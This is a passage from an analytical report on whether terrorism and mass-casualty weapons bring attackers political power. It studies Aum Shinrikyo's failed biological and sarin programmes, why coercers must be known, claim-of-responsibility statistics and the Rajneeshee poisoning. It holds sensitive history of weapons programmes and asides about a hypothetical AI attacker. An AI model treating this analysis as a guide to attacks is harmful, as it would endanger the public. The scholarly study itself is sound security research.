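People's reasons for joining a group need not determine what the group does. Soldiers often fight for their comrades, while their armies pursue a government's aims. The RAND study gives some support to this distinction. Each extra $2,700 that al-Qaeda in Iraq's provincial administration sent to a local branch was associated with about one more attack. The organisation was using money to carry out attacks, even though its members may have wanted companionship.

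Abrahms also claims that terrorist groups seldom take the chance to become peaceful political parties. This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Libicki's finding that 43 percent of the groups that ended did so by turning to non-violent politics. Of Thomas's 106 rebel groups, 36 explicitly asked for negotiations, which suggests they had some interest in a political outcome.

A group can rationally keep using a method that usually fails when every alternative is worse. A weak group in the invented example has a 5 percent chance of success whatever it does, so its failures give it no reason to change methods. It can also make sense for leaders to reject a compromise if they fear that the government will break its word once they disarm.

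A terrorist group may want a spectacle that draws attention to its cause, whereas Gwern's point about methods assumes that an effective terrorist would try to kill as many people as possible. Gwern takes the spectacle explanation from the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt but doubts it, because a long series of small, unpredictable killings could frighten a country even more. He points to the fear caused by the anthrax letters, which killed only five people. But fear is only part of coercion, and a government could not comply with a campaign that had no known author or demand.

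Wood points out that the dispute over why groups attack civilians depends partly on whether such attacks work. Groups have a political reason to carry them out if they bring concessions, as he and Thomas find, but companionship becomes a more attractive explanation if they never do. The two motives can operate together, and their mix probably varies between groups and within a single group.

### What five failures can establish

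The record of mass-casualty weapons is much smaller than any of these samples. The report's opening table lists five users, none of whom gained lasting power through the weapon. Suppose that each user had the same true chance of success, *s*, and that the cases were independent. The probability that all five would fail is then (1 − *s*)⁵. The highest success rate compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

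(1 − *s*)⁵ = 0.05, so *s* ≈ 0.45.

Five failures out of five are therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45 percent. For Fortna's 24 groups, the same calculation puts the limit at about 12 percent. Five cases are also too few to show that these weapons work worse than guns and bombs. If they succeeded 7 percent of the time, as Abrahms's terrorists did, five straight failures would still happen about 70 percent of the time. It would take 42 failures without a success to bring the limit below 7 percent.

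Even the 45 percent figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the cases are neither independent nor alike. The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the Rajneeshees' salmonella attack had little in common with a nerve-gas attack on a capital city. None of the five groups tied the weapon to a clear demand that a government could have met and survived. The record therefore provides almost no evidence of what such a weapon could achieve for an attacker with a limited aim.

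One smaller incident comes closer to success. In the early 1980s, activists calling themselves Dark Harvest left soil containing anthrax outside a British research centre. They had taken it from Gruinard, a Scottish island that the government had contaminated in wartime tests, and they wanted the government to clean up the island. It did so in 1986, and *Terrorism Is Not Effective* counts this as successful coercion. Including Dark Harvest as a sixth user would make the record one success in six and raise the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate to about 58 percent. But the activists infected nobody, and they demanded only that the government remove a danger it had created.

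## Aum Shinrikyo's weapons and its bid for power

Five cases are too few for statistics, but researchers know one of them, Aum Shinrikyo, in enough detail to follow it step by step. The group was richer than most terrorist groups and had more scientists. It ran for parliament, built a nerve-gas factory and killed people in two cities, but ended up further from power than when it started.

### A rich sect loses an election

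Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the sect's membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) puts worldwide membership at 20,000 to 40,000. Members in Russia, where Aum spent as much as $12 million paying off well-placed officials, probably account for much of the difference.

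One Aum leader estimated the sect's net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. That figure may be inaccurate, but the sect was clearly rich. Members donated money and paid from hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars for courses. Aum also ran restaurants, assembled and sold computers, and made illegal drugs.

Aum also made money from a kind of extortion that Olson calls "green mail". It threatened to build a compound in a town unless the town paid it to stay away, and several towns paid. This coercion succeeded without a weapon. The towns that paid knew who was threatening them and what they had to do, and they preferred paying to having Aum as a neighbour. Aum could keep its side of the bargain by staying away.

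In late 1989 Aum founded a political party, the Truth Party, to contest the parliamentary election of February 1990. The party warned voters that catastrophe would come unless Japan embraced Aum's teachings, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. According to an article reprinted in Cultic Studies Review's *A History of Aum* (2002), campaigners in elephant masks chanted Asahara's name to music, and 24 Aum candidates lost. Aum had spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. Asahara vowed revenge on the government, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

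Bleek thinks this defeat led Aum to decide to start an apocalypse instead of waiting for one. Asahara had been predicting the end of the world since 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers could avert it, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

But Aum was killing people before the vote. A follower drowned by accident during a ritual in late 1988, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. In early 1989, members killed the dead man's friend, who was trying to leave Aum. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and infant son. After deciding on that murder, Asahara asked his disciples to name the most potent poison.

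So the election can't explain why Aum turned to violence or became interested in poison, but it may explain why the violence spread from Aum's personal enemies to the general public. By April 1990, about two months after the vote, members were trying to poison the centre of Tokyo.

### Biological attacks that infected nobody

Aum's first choice was botulinum toxin, which causes paralysis and can kill in tiny amounts. The fullest account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. Danzig and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row, and estimated from their accounts that Aum made about 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin.

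In the spring of 1990, Aum members released large amounts of the liquid near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Aum had some warning that the liquid was useless, because it had no effect on mice in tests. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of illness.

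That autumn police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum's leaders thought a raid was imminent and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. In 1992 they began again, this time with anthrax. Bleek found no outside event that prompted the revival and attributes it to Asahara's whims.

The anthrax attack that investigators know best took place at Aum's headquarters in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo. On 1 July 1993 residents lodged 118 complaints about a foul smell from the building. Aum had already refused officials' request to inspect it. Officials collected some of the residue and refrigerated it, but they suspected only a nuisance and did not test it for bacteria. On 2 July the residents' protests forced Asahara to stop the release and agree to leave the building.

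Police learned what Aum had been doing only after the subway attack in 1995. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that all 48 bacterial colonies scientists later analysed from the one remaining sample matched a strain that is used to vaccinate animals and is generally harmless to healthy people.

The investigators also telephoned 39 medical facilities serving the area at greatest risk, where about 7,000 people lived. No doctor there recalled a case of anthrax or an unexplained illness resembling severe anthrax. The survey took place in 1999, six years after the release, so it could have missed a mild case, but it is very unlikely to have missed an epidemic.

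Aum tried several more times to spread toxin or anthrax, including an attempt timed for the crown prince's wedding in June 1993. None of these releases caused any known injury. Just before the sarin attack in March 1995, a member assigned to prepare a toxin attack on a subway station left out the toxin. Asahara concluded from the failures that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

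### Why the money bought so little killing

Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology, but he had little practical experience of growing bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought chemical weapons were more accessible to such a group because someone with the right training can follow written instructions.

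Aum filled its senior scientific posts from Asahara's circle of disciples, so loyalty counted for more than experience. Danzig's team found that leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Reporting that the toxin did not work would have meant disappointing a man who had ordered several murders. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that a paranoid and sometimes violent sect, prone to fantasy, is a poor place for sound scientific judgement.

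Secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. A university laboratory can ask an outside specialist about a doubtful sample, but Aum could not do so without risking exposure. Secrecy also limited discussion inside the sect. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves. In Bleek's view, facility staff often did not know what they were helping to make, so they were unlikely to notice that it was harmless.

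Aum was also in a hurry and easily distracted. It began producing anthrax in bulk without evidence that its strain could make anyone ill. Members looked into earthquake machines and plasma guns that would atomise people, and Aum bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. Even lax policing disrupted the work, as the dismantling in 1990 shows.

The chemical programme came much closer to what Asahara wanted. Olson describes a factory near Mount Fuji, disguised as a shrine, which Aum's engineers had designed to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. But an accident in the summer of 1994 put it out of use. Aum tried and failed to hire Russian chemical weapons engineers to restart it, and the factory was still idle when Aum attacked Tokyo the following March.

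Rosenau infers from Aum's failures that large-scale biological attacks are much harder than many people claim. Bleek agrees that they are harder than popular accounts suggest, but blames Aum's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task and thinks a later group might do better. Aum failed for so many independent reasons that the case doesn't show how much bungling and difficulty each contributed. Using a dangerous strain would have removed only one of those reasons, and Takahashi and colleagues list several other faults in the Kameido release that would even then have limited the number of infections.

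The evidence is also incomplete, partly because Danzig's team relied heavily on the memories of convicted members. *Anthrax revisited*, a review of anthrax and biosecurity, adds that the Japanese authorities uncovered only a small part of the biological programme and published only some of the evidence. The broad explanation is still fairly secure, because the laboratory tests and the absence of patients support what the members said. However, this explanation is based on the weaknesses of one human organisation, which an AI attacker might not share.

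### The two sarin attacks

In June 1994 three judges in Matsumoto were hearing a land lawsuit against Aum, which the sect's lawyers expected to lose. On the night of 27 June, members released sarin in the neighbourhood where the judges lived. According to Olson, seven people died and ambulances took about 500 others to hospital, where about 200 stayed at least one night. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) gives the death toll as eight, presumably because another victim died later. The judges survived, and the police did not connect the attack to Aum.

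By March 1995 the police were planning to raid Aum's facilities, and Aum had found out. On the morning of 20 March, members released sarin on five underground trains converging on Kasumigaseki, the Tokyo station that serves the national police headquarters and most of the major ministries. The attack affected 15 stations. Olson believes Aum meant to kill as many police officers as possible before the raids began.

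Estimates of the harm vary with what is counted. Olson reports 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital treatment. Zanders reports 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites an American government estimate that 6,000 people sought medical attention. The larger totals probably include many people with slight symptoms or none.

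### What Aum wanted

Asahara believed that a god had chosen him to found a new kingdom. In 1994 Aum reorganised its leadership as a shadow government, with departments named after ministries. Its chief scientist, Hideo Murai, headed the science and technology department. Olson reports that some Japanese analysts think Asahara decided after the electoral defeat to overthrow the state by force. Asahara preached that a final war would destroy Japan with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and that only Aum's followers would survive.

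Writers on Aum differ over which of these ideas best explains the attacks. Olson emphasises political power. In his view, Aum could not win power legally and was hopelessly outnumbered by the police and army, so unconventional weapons were a logical step. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in his 1999 book *Destroying the World to Save It*, emphasises prophecy and describes a guru and disciples who stopped waiting for the end of the world and tried to bring it about. The scholar of religion Ian Reader, in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), focuses more on the sect's inner life, tracing how violence within the group and a growing sense of persecution turned Aum against society.

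Danzig and colleagues were mainly interested in how Aum developed its weapons. But their interviews, as Bleek retells them, also suggest that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for members to leave, because they could now go to prison. This fits Reader's account better than one in which Aum followed a fixed plan to seize the state.

According to Takahashi and colleagues, members who testified about the Kameido release said they had expected an anthrax epidemic to set off a world war that would leave Asahara ruling the world. They said this after their arrest, and some may have wanted to present themselves as dupes of a mad prophet. Even so, it is hard to think of a more modest purpose for releasing anthrax from the sect's own headquarters.

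Self-protection explains the two sarin attacks better than the prophecy or Asahara's wish to rule. Aum aimed the first at judges who were about to rule against it, and used the second to try to stop detectives who were about to search its buildings. But delaying a lawsuit and a search did not require a factory to make thousands of kilograms of nerve agent a year. Probably the long-term programme served the prophecy and Asahara's wish to rule, while immediate threats to the sect determined when and where it used sarin.

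If so, Aum used its most effective weapon to deal with emergencies, before it had any plan for turning the weapon into power.

### Why the attacks brought no power

| Attack | Apparent purpose | Known human harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum releases around Tokyo, 1990 | To hasten the apocalypse | None | Nobody noticed |
| Anthrax release at Kameido, 1993 | To start a war that would make Asahara ruler | No infections found | Neighbours forced Aum out of the building |
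| Sarin in Matsumoto, 1994 | To stop an adverse court ruling | 7 or 8 dead, about 500 taken to hospital | The judges survived |
| Sarin in Tokyo, 1995 | To stop police raids | 12 or 13 dead, thousands injured | Police raided Aum within 48 hours |

Aum made no public demands with any of these attacks. Its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, appeared on television so often after the subway attack that he gained teenage fans. He could have used those appearances to tell the country what Aum wanted and what would happen if the government refused. But he was there to defend the sect, and by making a threat he would in effect have admitted that Aum was responsible for the attacks.

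Aum could not both hide its responsibility and bargain over the next attack. As long as Aum stayed silent, the government could not prevent another attack by giving in, however many people the gas killed. Admitting responsibility would have brought in the police, and Aum had attacked the subway to keep them away.

The sarin attacks are better understood as attempts to use brute force to prevent a court ruling and a police search by killing the judges and detectives responsible. But the courts and police could replace them, so even a deadlier attack would mostly have caused delay. The Tokyo attack caused little or no delay. The police had received protective equipment from the army the week before, which suggests that they already expected to find chemical weapons.

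Aum also could not have taken the state by force. It had bought Soviet rifles and a military transport helicopter and had tried to make its own rifles, but its 10,000 Japanese members were roughly one in 12,500 of the country's people, and only about a dozen had taken part in the attacks. It had named its departments after ministries, but nobody outside the sect would have obeyed their officials. The 1990 election had already shown how little public support Aum had.

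### What Japan did to Aum

Police arrested more than 200 key members in the weeks after the subway attack. Japanese authorities revoked Aum's legal status as a religious organisation, and Russia closed Aum's operations there and seized its assets. By 1999 about 120 members were in jail, on trial or convicted. Yet Aum was recruiting again. Olson reports that it held 50 seminars a month and had at least 700 members living in its communities.

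Parliament responded in 1999 with a law on groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. The law lets an independent body, the Public Security Examination Commission, place such a group under surveillance for up to three years at a time. The group must report its members, property and assets every three months, and officers of the Public Security Intelligence Agency may inspect its premises. The commission can also bar the group from using buildings or receiving gifts for up to six months.

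The commission put Aum under surveillance in January 2000 and has renewed the order eight times. The current order runs until 31 January 2027, and the agency applied for a ninth renewal on 2 November 2026, according to *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* on the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). From the January 2024 renewal to the end of October 2026, officers carried out 106 inspections in 15 prefectures.

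Japan hanged Asahara and six of his followers on 6 July 2018, and six more followers later that month. In February 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld an order that the government hand over Asahara's remains to his second daughter. The government had argued that followers would misuse them, according to Jiji Press' *High Court Orders Ex-Aum Leader’s Remains Handed Over to 2nd Daughter* (2026).

Three successor groups remain. Aleph, the best known, openly reveres Asahara, as does a smaller group that left it in 2015, which officials call Yamada's group. The third, Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), is led by Joyu and claims to have broken with Asahara. Together the three had about 1,600 members in January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, an annual review of security threats. That is about a sixth of Aum's Japanese membership before the subway attack.

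In its review, the agency that carries out the surveillance says that all three groups are still dangerous and under Asahara's influence, and that Joyu only pretends to reject him. The agency has an interest in describing the threat as serious. It also believes that Aleph hides assets to avoid compensating victims.

It claims that Asahara's second son has secretly directed Aleph since about 2014 under the title "guru". The son denies ever having been a member. Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) reports that he has sued the government over an attempted inspection of his home.

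The commission agreed with the agency in September 2026. It found that the son and his mother belonged to Aleph and that the group had failed to report them, according to its summary of the decision, *決定の概要* (2026). Aleph had also failed to report eight businesses and at least ten bank accounts. The commission's order, the eighth of its kind against the group, barred Aleph for six months from using all or part of 15 sites and from receiving gifts.

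The attacks changed Japanese policy, but the change gave the state more power over Aum. Jones and Libicki reasonably credit policing with ending Aum's terrorism. The organisation has outlived its founder and kept some of his followers together, but its successor Aleph cannot use its own halls freely.

### Whether a deadlier attack would have changed the outcome

The Strategist argues that, with a little more time or luck, Aum could have killed tens of thousands of people. That is more plausible for sarin than for anthrax, since the sarin worked and the factory might have returned to use. CNAS (2011), announcing the study by Danzig's team, quotes their comparison of such groups to the chambers of a revolver, many of them harmless but some loaded. Aum's low death toll was partly luck, and if its political failure depended on that luck, the failure would be weak evidence that mass-casualty weapons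 don't help terrorists achieve political goals.

If the subway attack had killed 13,000 people instead of 13, and Aum had otherwise behaved the same way, the government would still have had no demand to grant. It would not have offered Aum anything, and it would have had more reason to destroy the sect. The police already knew where to look, though they might have started later if many of their officers had died.

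A deadlier attack on Kasumigaseki might have killed ministers and senior officials and left the central government unable to function for a time. Even in that case, the most favourable to a seizure of power, Japan would have had police forces in every prefecture, military bases across the country and tens of thousands of American troops. Aum had no comparable force to occupy the ministries or restore order. The disorder could have brought down a cabinet or led to harsh emergency laws, but other politicians or the army would have taken control.

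Aum would have had its best chance if it had demanded less. Suppose it had kept a large hidden stock of sarin and threatened after the attack to use it if police entered its compounds. This would have been deterrence rather than compellence, and a government with thousands of dead might well have hesitated, since some Japanese towns had already paid Aum to stay away.

But those towns could expect Aum to leave them alone once they had paid. Leaving the compounds alone would have given a sect that preached a final war more time to make gas, so the government would have thought a further attack nearly as likely after compliance as after refusal. In the earlier inequality, with invented values of 100 for *H*, 0.9 for *p* and 0.8 for *q*, giving in is worthwhile only if the loss from complying is less than 10. Letting Aum keep its factory would surely have been a greater loss. A raid also offered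 some chance of finding the gas before anyone used it, which would lower *p* further.

Even if the threat had worked, Aum would have kept its compounds but not gained control of Japan. To rule the country, it would have needed people outside the sect to obey it, and killing tens of thousands of them would have been unlikely to win over the rest.

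## Why a coercer must be known, and when an attacker need not be

Aum did not claim responsibility for its attacks, and most terrorist attacks go unclaimed. But a group that wants concessions would seem to need to be known, since a government can't satisfy someone it can't identify. For this reason, Abrahms includes anonymous attacks in his list of habits that don't fit the strategic view of terrorism, which *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* quotes.

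### What a target has to know

A target that is fairly sure who attacked it may still refuse to yield. In the earlier invented example, the target made a concession it valued at 30 to avoid an expected harm of 40. Now suppose it is only 60 percent sure that this group carried out the attack. If someone else did it, satisfying the group changes nothing, so yielding is worth only 0.6 × 40 = 24. That is less than the 30 it would give up, so the target refuses. It would have to be more than 75 percent sure before it gave in.

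A public claim can remove that doubt and state the demand. *Taking Responsibility* (Min 2013) gives the example of the Shabab, a Somali Islamist group that killed more than 70 people in coordinated bombings in Uganda. The group said it attacked because Uganda had sent troops to Somalia, and it threatened to attack Burundi next unless Burundi withdrew its own troops. Both governments knew who was threatening them and how to comply, but they kept their troops in Somalia, so a clear claim does not guarantee a concession.

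### How often groups claim attacks

Terrorist groups once normally claimed their attacks. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Age of Anonymous Terrorism*, groups such as the Red Brigades and Black September wanted their names known and feared, and usually claimed attacks quickly. Wright (2009) collected figures from earlier studies that show a steep fall in claims since then, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the decline has continued.

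| Period | Share of attacks claimed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 61% | Wright |
| 1980s | 40% | Wright |
| Late 1990s to 2004 | 14.5% | Wright |
| 1998–2011 | 12.9% | Min |
| 2019 | Under 10% | Small Wars Journal |

Only about half of the claims in the third row could be confirmed. The rows also come from different compilations, so part of the decline may reflect better recording of small local attacks that nobody would have bothered to claim.

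Min's figure comes from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of incidents kept at the University of Maryland. After excluding failed and doubtful cases, he found that groups had claimed 3,450 of 26,756 attacks. The share claimed ranged from 57 percent in Israel to less than 1 percent in Thailand.

He then looked at what made a claim more likely. Suicide attacks had roughly three times the odds of being claimed, other things being equal, and the odds more than doubled if a group had claimed another attack within the previous week. Claims were also more common in democracies and in countries with several active groups.

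In *Voice and silence*, Aaron Hoffman (2010) had already argued that competition encourages groups to claim attacks, because supporters can't reward the right group unless it identifies itself. His evidence came from Israel and the Palestinian territories, where groups claimed 200 of 356 attacks. The pattern is less reliable worldwide. In *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, Abrahms and Conrad (2016) found that competition raised the chance of a claim, lowered it or made no difference, depending on how they measured competition.

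Min also expected groups with limited aims to claim attacks more often than revolutionaries, because a group seeking a negotiated deal has to explain its terms. His evidence comes mainly from case studies of three organisations in Pakistan. The Basque separatist group ETA, which claimed about half its attacks, also fits.

### Why a group stays silent

Bruce Hoffman and David Rapoport complained in 1997 that scholars had neglected unclaimed attacks, which don't fit the usual picture of terrorism as communication. In *Why Terrorists Don't Claim Credit*, Hoffman pointed out that silence protects attackers from retaliation and public anger. Min drew partly on Rapoport's *To Claim or Not to Claim* for the idea that attackers of religious sites care more about divine approval than popular support, and did find fewer claims for such attacks. But religion is a poor general explanation for unclaimed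 attacks, since Abrahms and Conrad found that Islamist groups claimed attacks about as readily as other groups did.

Abrahms and Conrad instead suggest that leaders often disapprove of attacks their followers have carried out. Leaders tend to be older and more experienced, and many have concluded that killing civilians hurts the cause. Recruits have fewer resources and find soft targets easier, and some want to impress their comrades. A leader who can't prevent an attack on civilians can at least avoid claiming it for the group.

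They tested this on the Global Terrorism Database, nominally from 1977 to 2011. Groups claimed 16 percent of attacks on military and government targets and 12 percent of attacks on civilians. With controls for deaths, methods and other factors, an attack on civilians was 29 percent less likely to be claimed. Where they had data, more than one group claimed the same attack in 15 percent of military and government cases and 9 percent of civilian ones, though there were only 74 such disputes in all.

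The gap was wider for the Afghan Taliban, who claimed 42 percent of their attacks on military and government targets between 2001 and 2011 but only 27 percent of those on civilians. Their leaders sometimes took credit for attacks that an allied network carried out on military bases. When gunmen attacked the Red Cross office in Jalalabad, the leadership denied involvement.

These results explain some of the variation in claiming but not why silence is so common. Groups failed to claim five out of six attacks even when the target was a soldier or an official. The evidence is also less independent of Min's than it looks. Min notes that the database has recorded claims consistently only since 1998, so most of Abrahms and Conrad's usable cases probably come from the years he studied.

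*Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) describes four kinds of lie that can serve a group's interests. A group may claim someone else's attack, stage an attack so that a rival gets the blame, disown an attack that has turned out badly (the paper's "hot-potato problem"), or say nothing. ETA disowned a killing in 1985 after learning that the victim, a taxi driver, was the cousin of the bishop of Bilbao. American University's *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014), a summary of the same research, reports that 12.4 percent of attacks between 1998 and 2011 were claimed, close to Min's figure.

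False claims of responsibility also make true ones less useful, because a government that hears from three groups after a bombing has to work out which of them could stop the next one.

### The dilemma of a deadly attack

A group that claims an attack can bargain with the government, but the government then knows whom to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group values a concession at 100 and would count its own destruction as a loss of 200. After a small bombing, claiming responsibility raises the chance of a concession by 10 percentage points and the chance of destruction by 3. The expected gain is 10 and the expected loss is 6, so the group claims the attack. After a massacre, a claim might raise the chance of destruction by 30 points, making the expected loss 60. The group would then stay silent unless the claim raised the chance of a concession by more than 60 points.

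Research is divided on whether this fear grows with the death toll. Min found that claims of attacks on private citizens and their property became less common as deaths rose. Abrahms and Conrad found no significant difference between deadlier and less deadly attacks on civilians. Contrary to Min, *When to Take Credit for Terrorism* (Kearns 2021), a comparison across countries, found that groups claimed more attacks as deaths at civilian targets rose, while outsiders' attributions to a particular group became less common.

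This evidence is a weak guide to mass-casualty weapons because attacks on that scale are so rare. More than three-quarters of the attacks in Min's data killed two people or fewer. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the largest terrorist attack on record, do fit the dilemma. Osama bin Laden denied responsibility within days and did not openly claim the attacks until 2004. The denial did not protect him, because the United States was already sure he was responsible and was bombing Afghanistan within a month of the attacks.

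### Known without a claim

A government can sometimes tell who attacked it even if no group claims responsibility, because few groups have both the means and the motive for a given attack. If the group's demands are already public, the government may also understand what the group wants. The group might then benefit from being known to its target while other countries still want more proof before they support retaliation.

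Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, argue that anger helps produce this split, because angry people feel certain and want someone to blame. They asked 402 adults in the United States to read about an invented terrorist attack that caused hundreds of casualties. In the story, intelligence and media reports pointed to a fictional group that wanted foreign troops out of its homeland. They varied whether the attack hit the reader's own country or another, and whether the group claimed it.

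When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of readers whose own country had been hit were at least somewhat confident that the group was responsible, compared with 34 percent of those reading about a foreign country. Anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference. When the group had claimed the attack, readers' confidence did not differ significantly by which country had been hit.

So being attacked made people more willing to name a culprit, but nearly half of the people in the target country still didn't name the group with any confidence. With the figures in the earlier example, a government that was only 51 percent sure would refuse. The comparison is loose, because the experiment's percentage is a share of people, not one government's degree of certainty. Anger may also lead a country to blame the wrong group, and an angry government is unlikely to make concessions.

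Attributions of real attacks are often uncertain too. Of the unclaimed attacks that Min's database attributes to a group and rates for certainty, about 70 percent have an uncertain attribution. The database lists no group for 56 percent of the attacks in his data.

In October 2000 suicide bombers in a boat killed 17 American sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen. Al-Qaeda had already vowed to drive American forces from Muslim lands, and the US government suspected it from the start. According to Pischedda and colleagues, Presidents Clinton and Bush both held back from retaliating because they lacked firm proof. Al-Qaeda's silence, or at least the shortage of evidence, protected it for a time, but the United States did not withdraw its forces as al-Qaeda had wanted.

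### Partial ways out

An attacker could try to prove that it carried out an attack without revealing its real identity, by using a pseudonym and including details in its messages that only the culprit could know. The National Interest's *Why Terrorists Do—and Don't—Take Credit for Attacks* describes a claim that was immediately dismissed because it lacked such details. A secret code can link later messages to the first, and a digital signature could do this for any sender, human or AI.

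Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, for a while made credible demands without revealing his identity. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He signed himself "FC", wrote as though he were a group, and gave *The New York Times* a secret number to authenticate his letters. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay against industrial society, and *The Washington Post* printed it that September.

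He coerced successfully while anonymous, but his demand was very easy to meet. His assurance was also only partial, because he reserved the right to keep sabotaging property. The FBI arrested him in April 1996 after his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in the essay. An anonymous coercer with bigger demands would have to negotiate for longer, and every message would give investigators more evidence.

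A group could also make its threats privately, since a government might yield more easily if the public never learned of them. Pischedda and colleagues discuss research on states that bargain this way through covert action, with each side keeping the other's secret to stop a dispute from escalating. The United States, for instance, concealed its knowledge that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War.

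After a chemical or biological attack, though, the public would already know about the dead and injured, and a government would have little reason to keep the attacker's message secret. It might well publish the message to help identify the sender. Secrecy also weakens the bargain, because an attacker can't publicly accuse a government of breaking a secret promise. A large concession, such as withdrawing an army, is also impossible to hide.

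A front group lets the real attacker make a public demand under another name. Ten gunmen killed about 160 people in Mumbai in November 2008, and an unknown group calling itself the Deccan Mujahideen claimed the attack by email. Investigators soon used intercepted phone calls and a gunman captured alive to trace the attack to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. Even if the new name had hidden the attackers, it would not have helped them bargain. An unknown front has no record of keeping promises, and the target can't tell whether it controls the people with the weapons. The front could prove its control by showing its links to a known group, but that would expose the group.

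### Aims that need no claim

All these difficulties arise because the attacker needs the target to cooperate. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016) argues that attackers are least likely to claim responsibility for a computer attack when it succeeds whether or not the target complies. A spy who has copied a file, for example, has no reason to announce it.

The same is true of an attacker who wants someone dead. Aum didn't need to claim its attack in Matsumoto to stop the judges there; it only needed its gas to kill them. In most of Min's models, assassinations are claimed less often than other attacks, though the difference is not always statistically significant. But killing someone who can be replaced, such as a judge, may only cause a delay.

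Other attackers want to influence people who are trying to make peace, which Kydd and Walter call spoiling. An attack during negotiations makes each side doubt that the other can control its own extremists, or even wants to. Min argues that this doubt is greater when nobody knows who was responsible. He tested the idea with elections and found that the odds of a group claiming an attack were 40 to 50 percent lower in the week before one. That is consistent with spoiling, but groups may also keep quiet because they fear losing public support, and Min did not test peace talks directly.

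Provocation is Kydd and Walter's term for attacks meant to draw a government into brutal retaliation that turns people against it. Staying silent can also help with this, since a government that doesn't know whom to punish may punish too many people. An attacker can also set two other groups against each other. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the golden dome of the al-Askari shrine in Samarra, one of the holiest Shia sites in Iraq. Nobody claimed the attack, though most observers blame al-Qaeda in Iraq. Shia militias took revenge on Sunnis in general, and the bombing helped turn sectarian killing into near civil war. But within about a year, al-Qaeda in Iraq was losing ground to Sunni tribes and American troops.

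Spoiling and provocation are easier than coercion because they only have to make things worse, but for the same reason they leave the attacker with little control over what follows.

### The plot to win a county election

The Rajneeshees had a more specific goal in 1984, control of the government of Wasco County, Oregon, and they also needed to keep their role secret. They were followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh who had bought a ranch in the county in 1981 and begun building a city on it. Their neighbours and the county authorities resisted. Two of the three county commissioners' seats were up for election in November 1984, and winning both would have given the commune a majority.

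The commune didn't have enough votes, so its leaders bused in thousands of homeless people from cities across the country, hoping to register them as voters. A small group around Ma Anand Sheela, the guru's secretary, who ran the commune, also planned to make residents outside it too ill to vote.

In August, members poisoned two hostile commissioners who visited the ranch, and one became seriously ill. In September, they contaminated food in restaurants in The Dalles, the county's largest town, as a trial run for election day. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis*, a 1997 study by Török and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, counted 751 cases in two waves. At least 45 people went to hospital, and nobody died.

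The trial run showed that the group could make hundreds of people ill without being caught. Even so, 751 cases could have removed at most 751 votes, and only if every patient was an opponent who was ill on election day. The poisoning could therefore have decided the election only if the homeless voters had already made the margin small. The plan for those voters collapsed in October, when the county required all new registrants to attend eligibility hearings. The leaders gave up on the election and did not repeat the poisoning. Many residents suspected the commune and turned out to vote against it, and it won neither seat.

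The Rajneeshees never claimed the attack because an election won by poisoning voters would be useful to them only while people believed it was fair. Their choice of a common cause of food poisoning helped conceal the attack. Health investigators could not find any food, water supply or supplier that all the affected restaurants shared, and state officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. An Oregon congressman, James Weaver, accused the commune in a speech in February 1985, but he had no proof.

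The conspirators' role stayed secret for about a year, until their own group exposed them. Sheela and several associates left for Europe in September 1985 after falling out with Rajneesh, who then publicly accused them of the poisoning and other crimes. Investigators searched the commune's laboratory and found a salmonella strain that matched the one from the outbreak, and former members described the plot.

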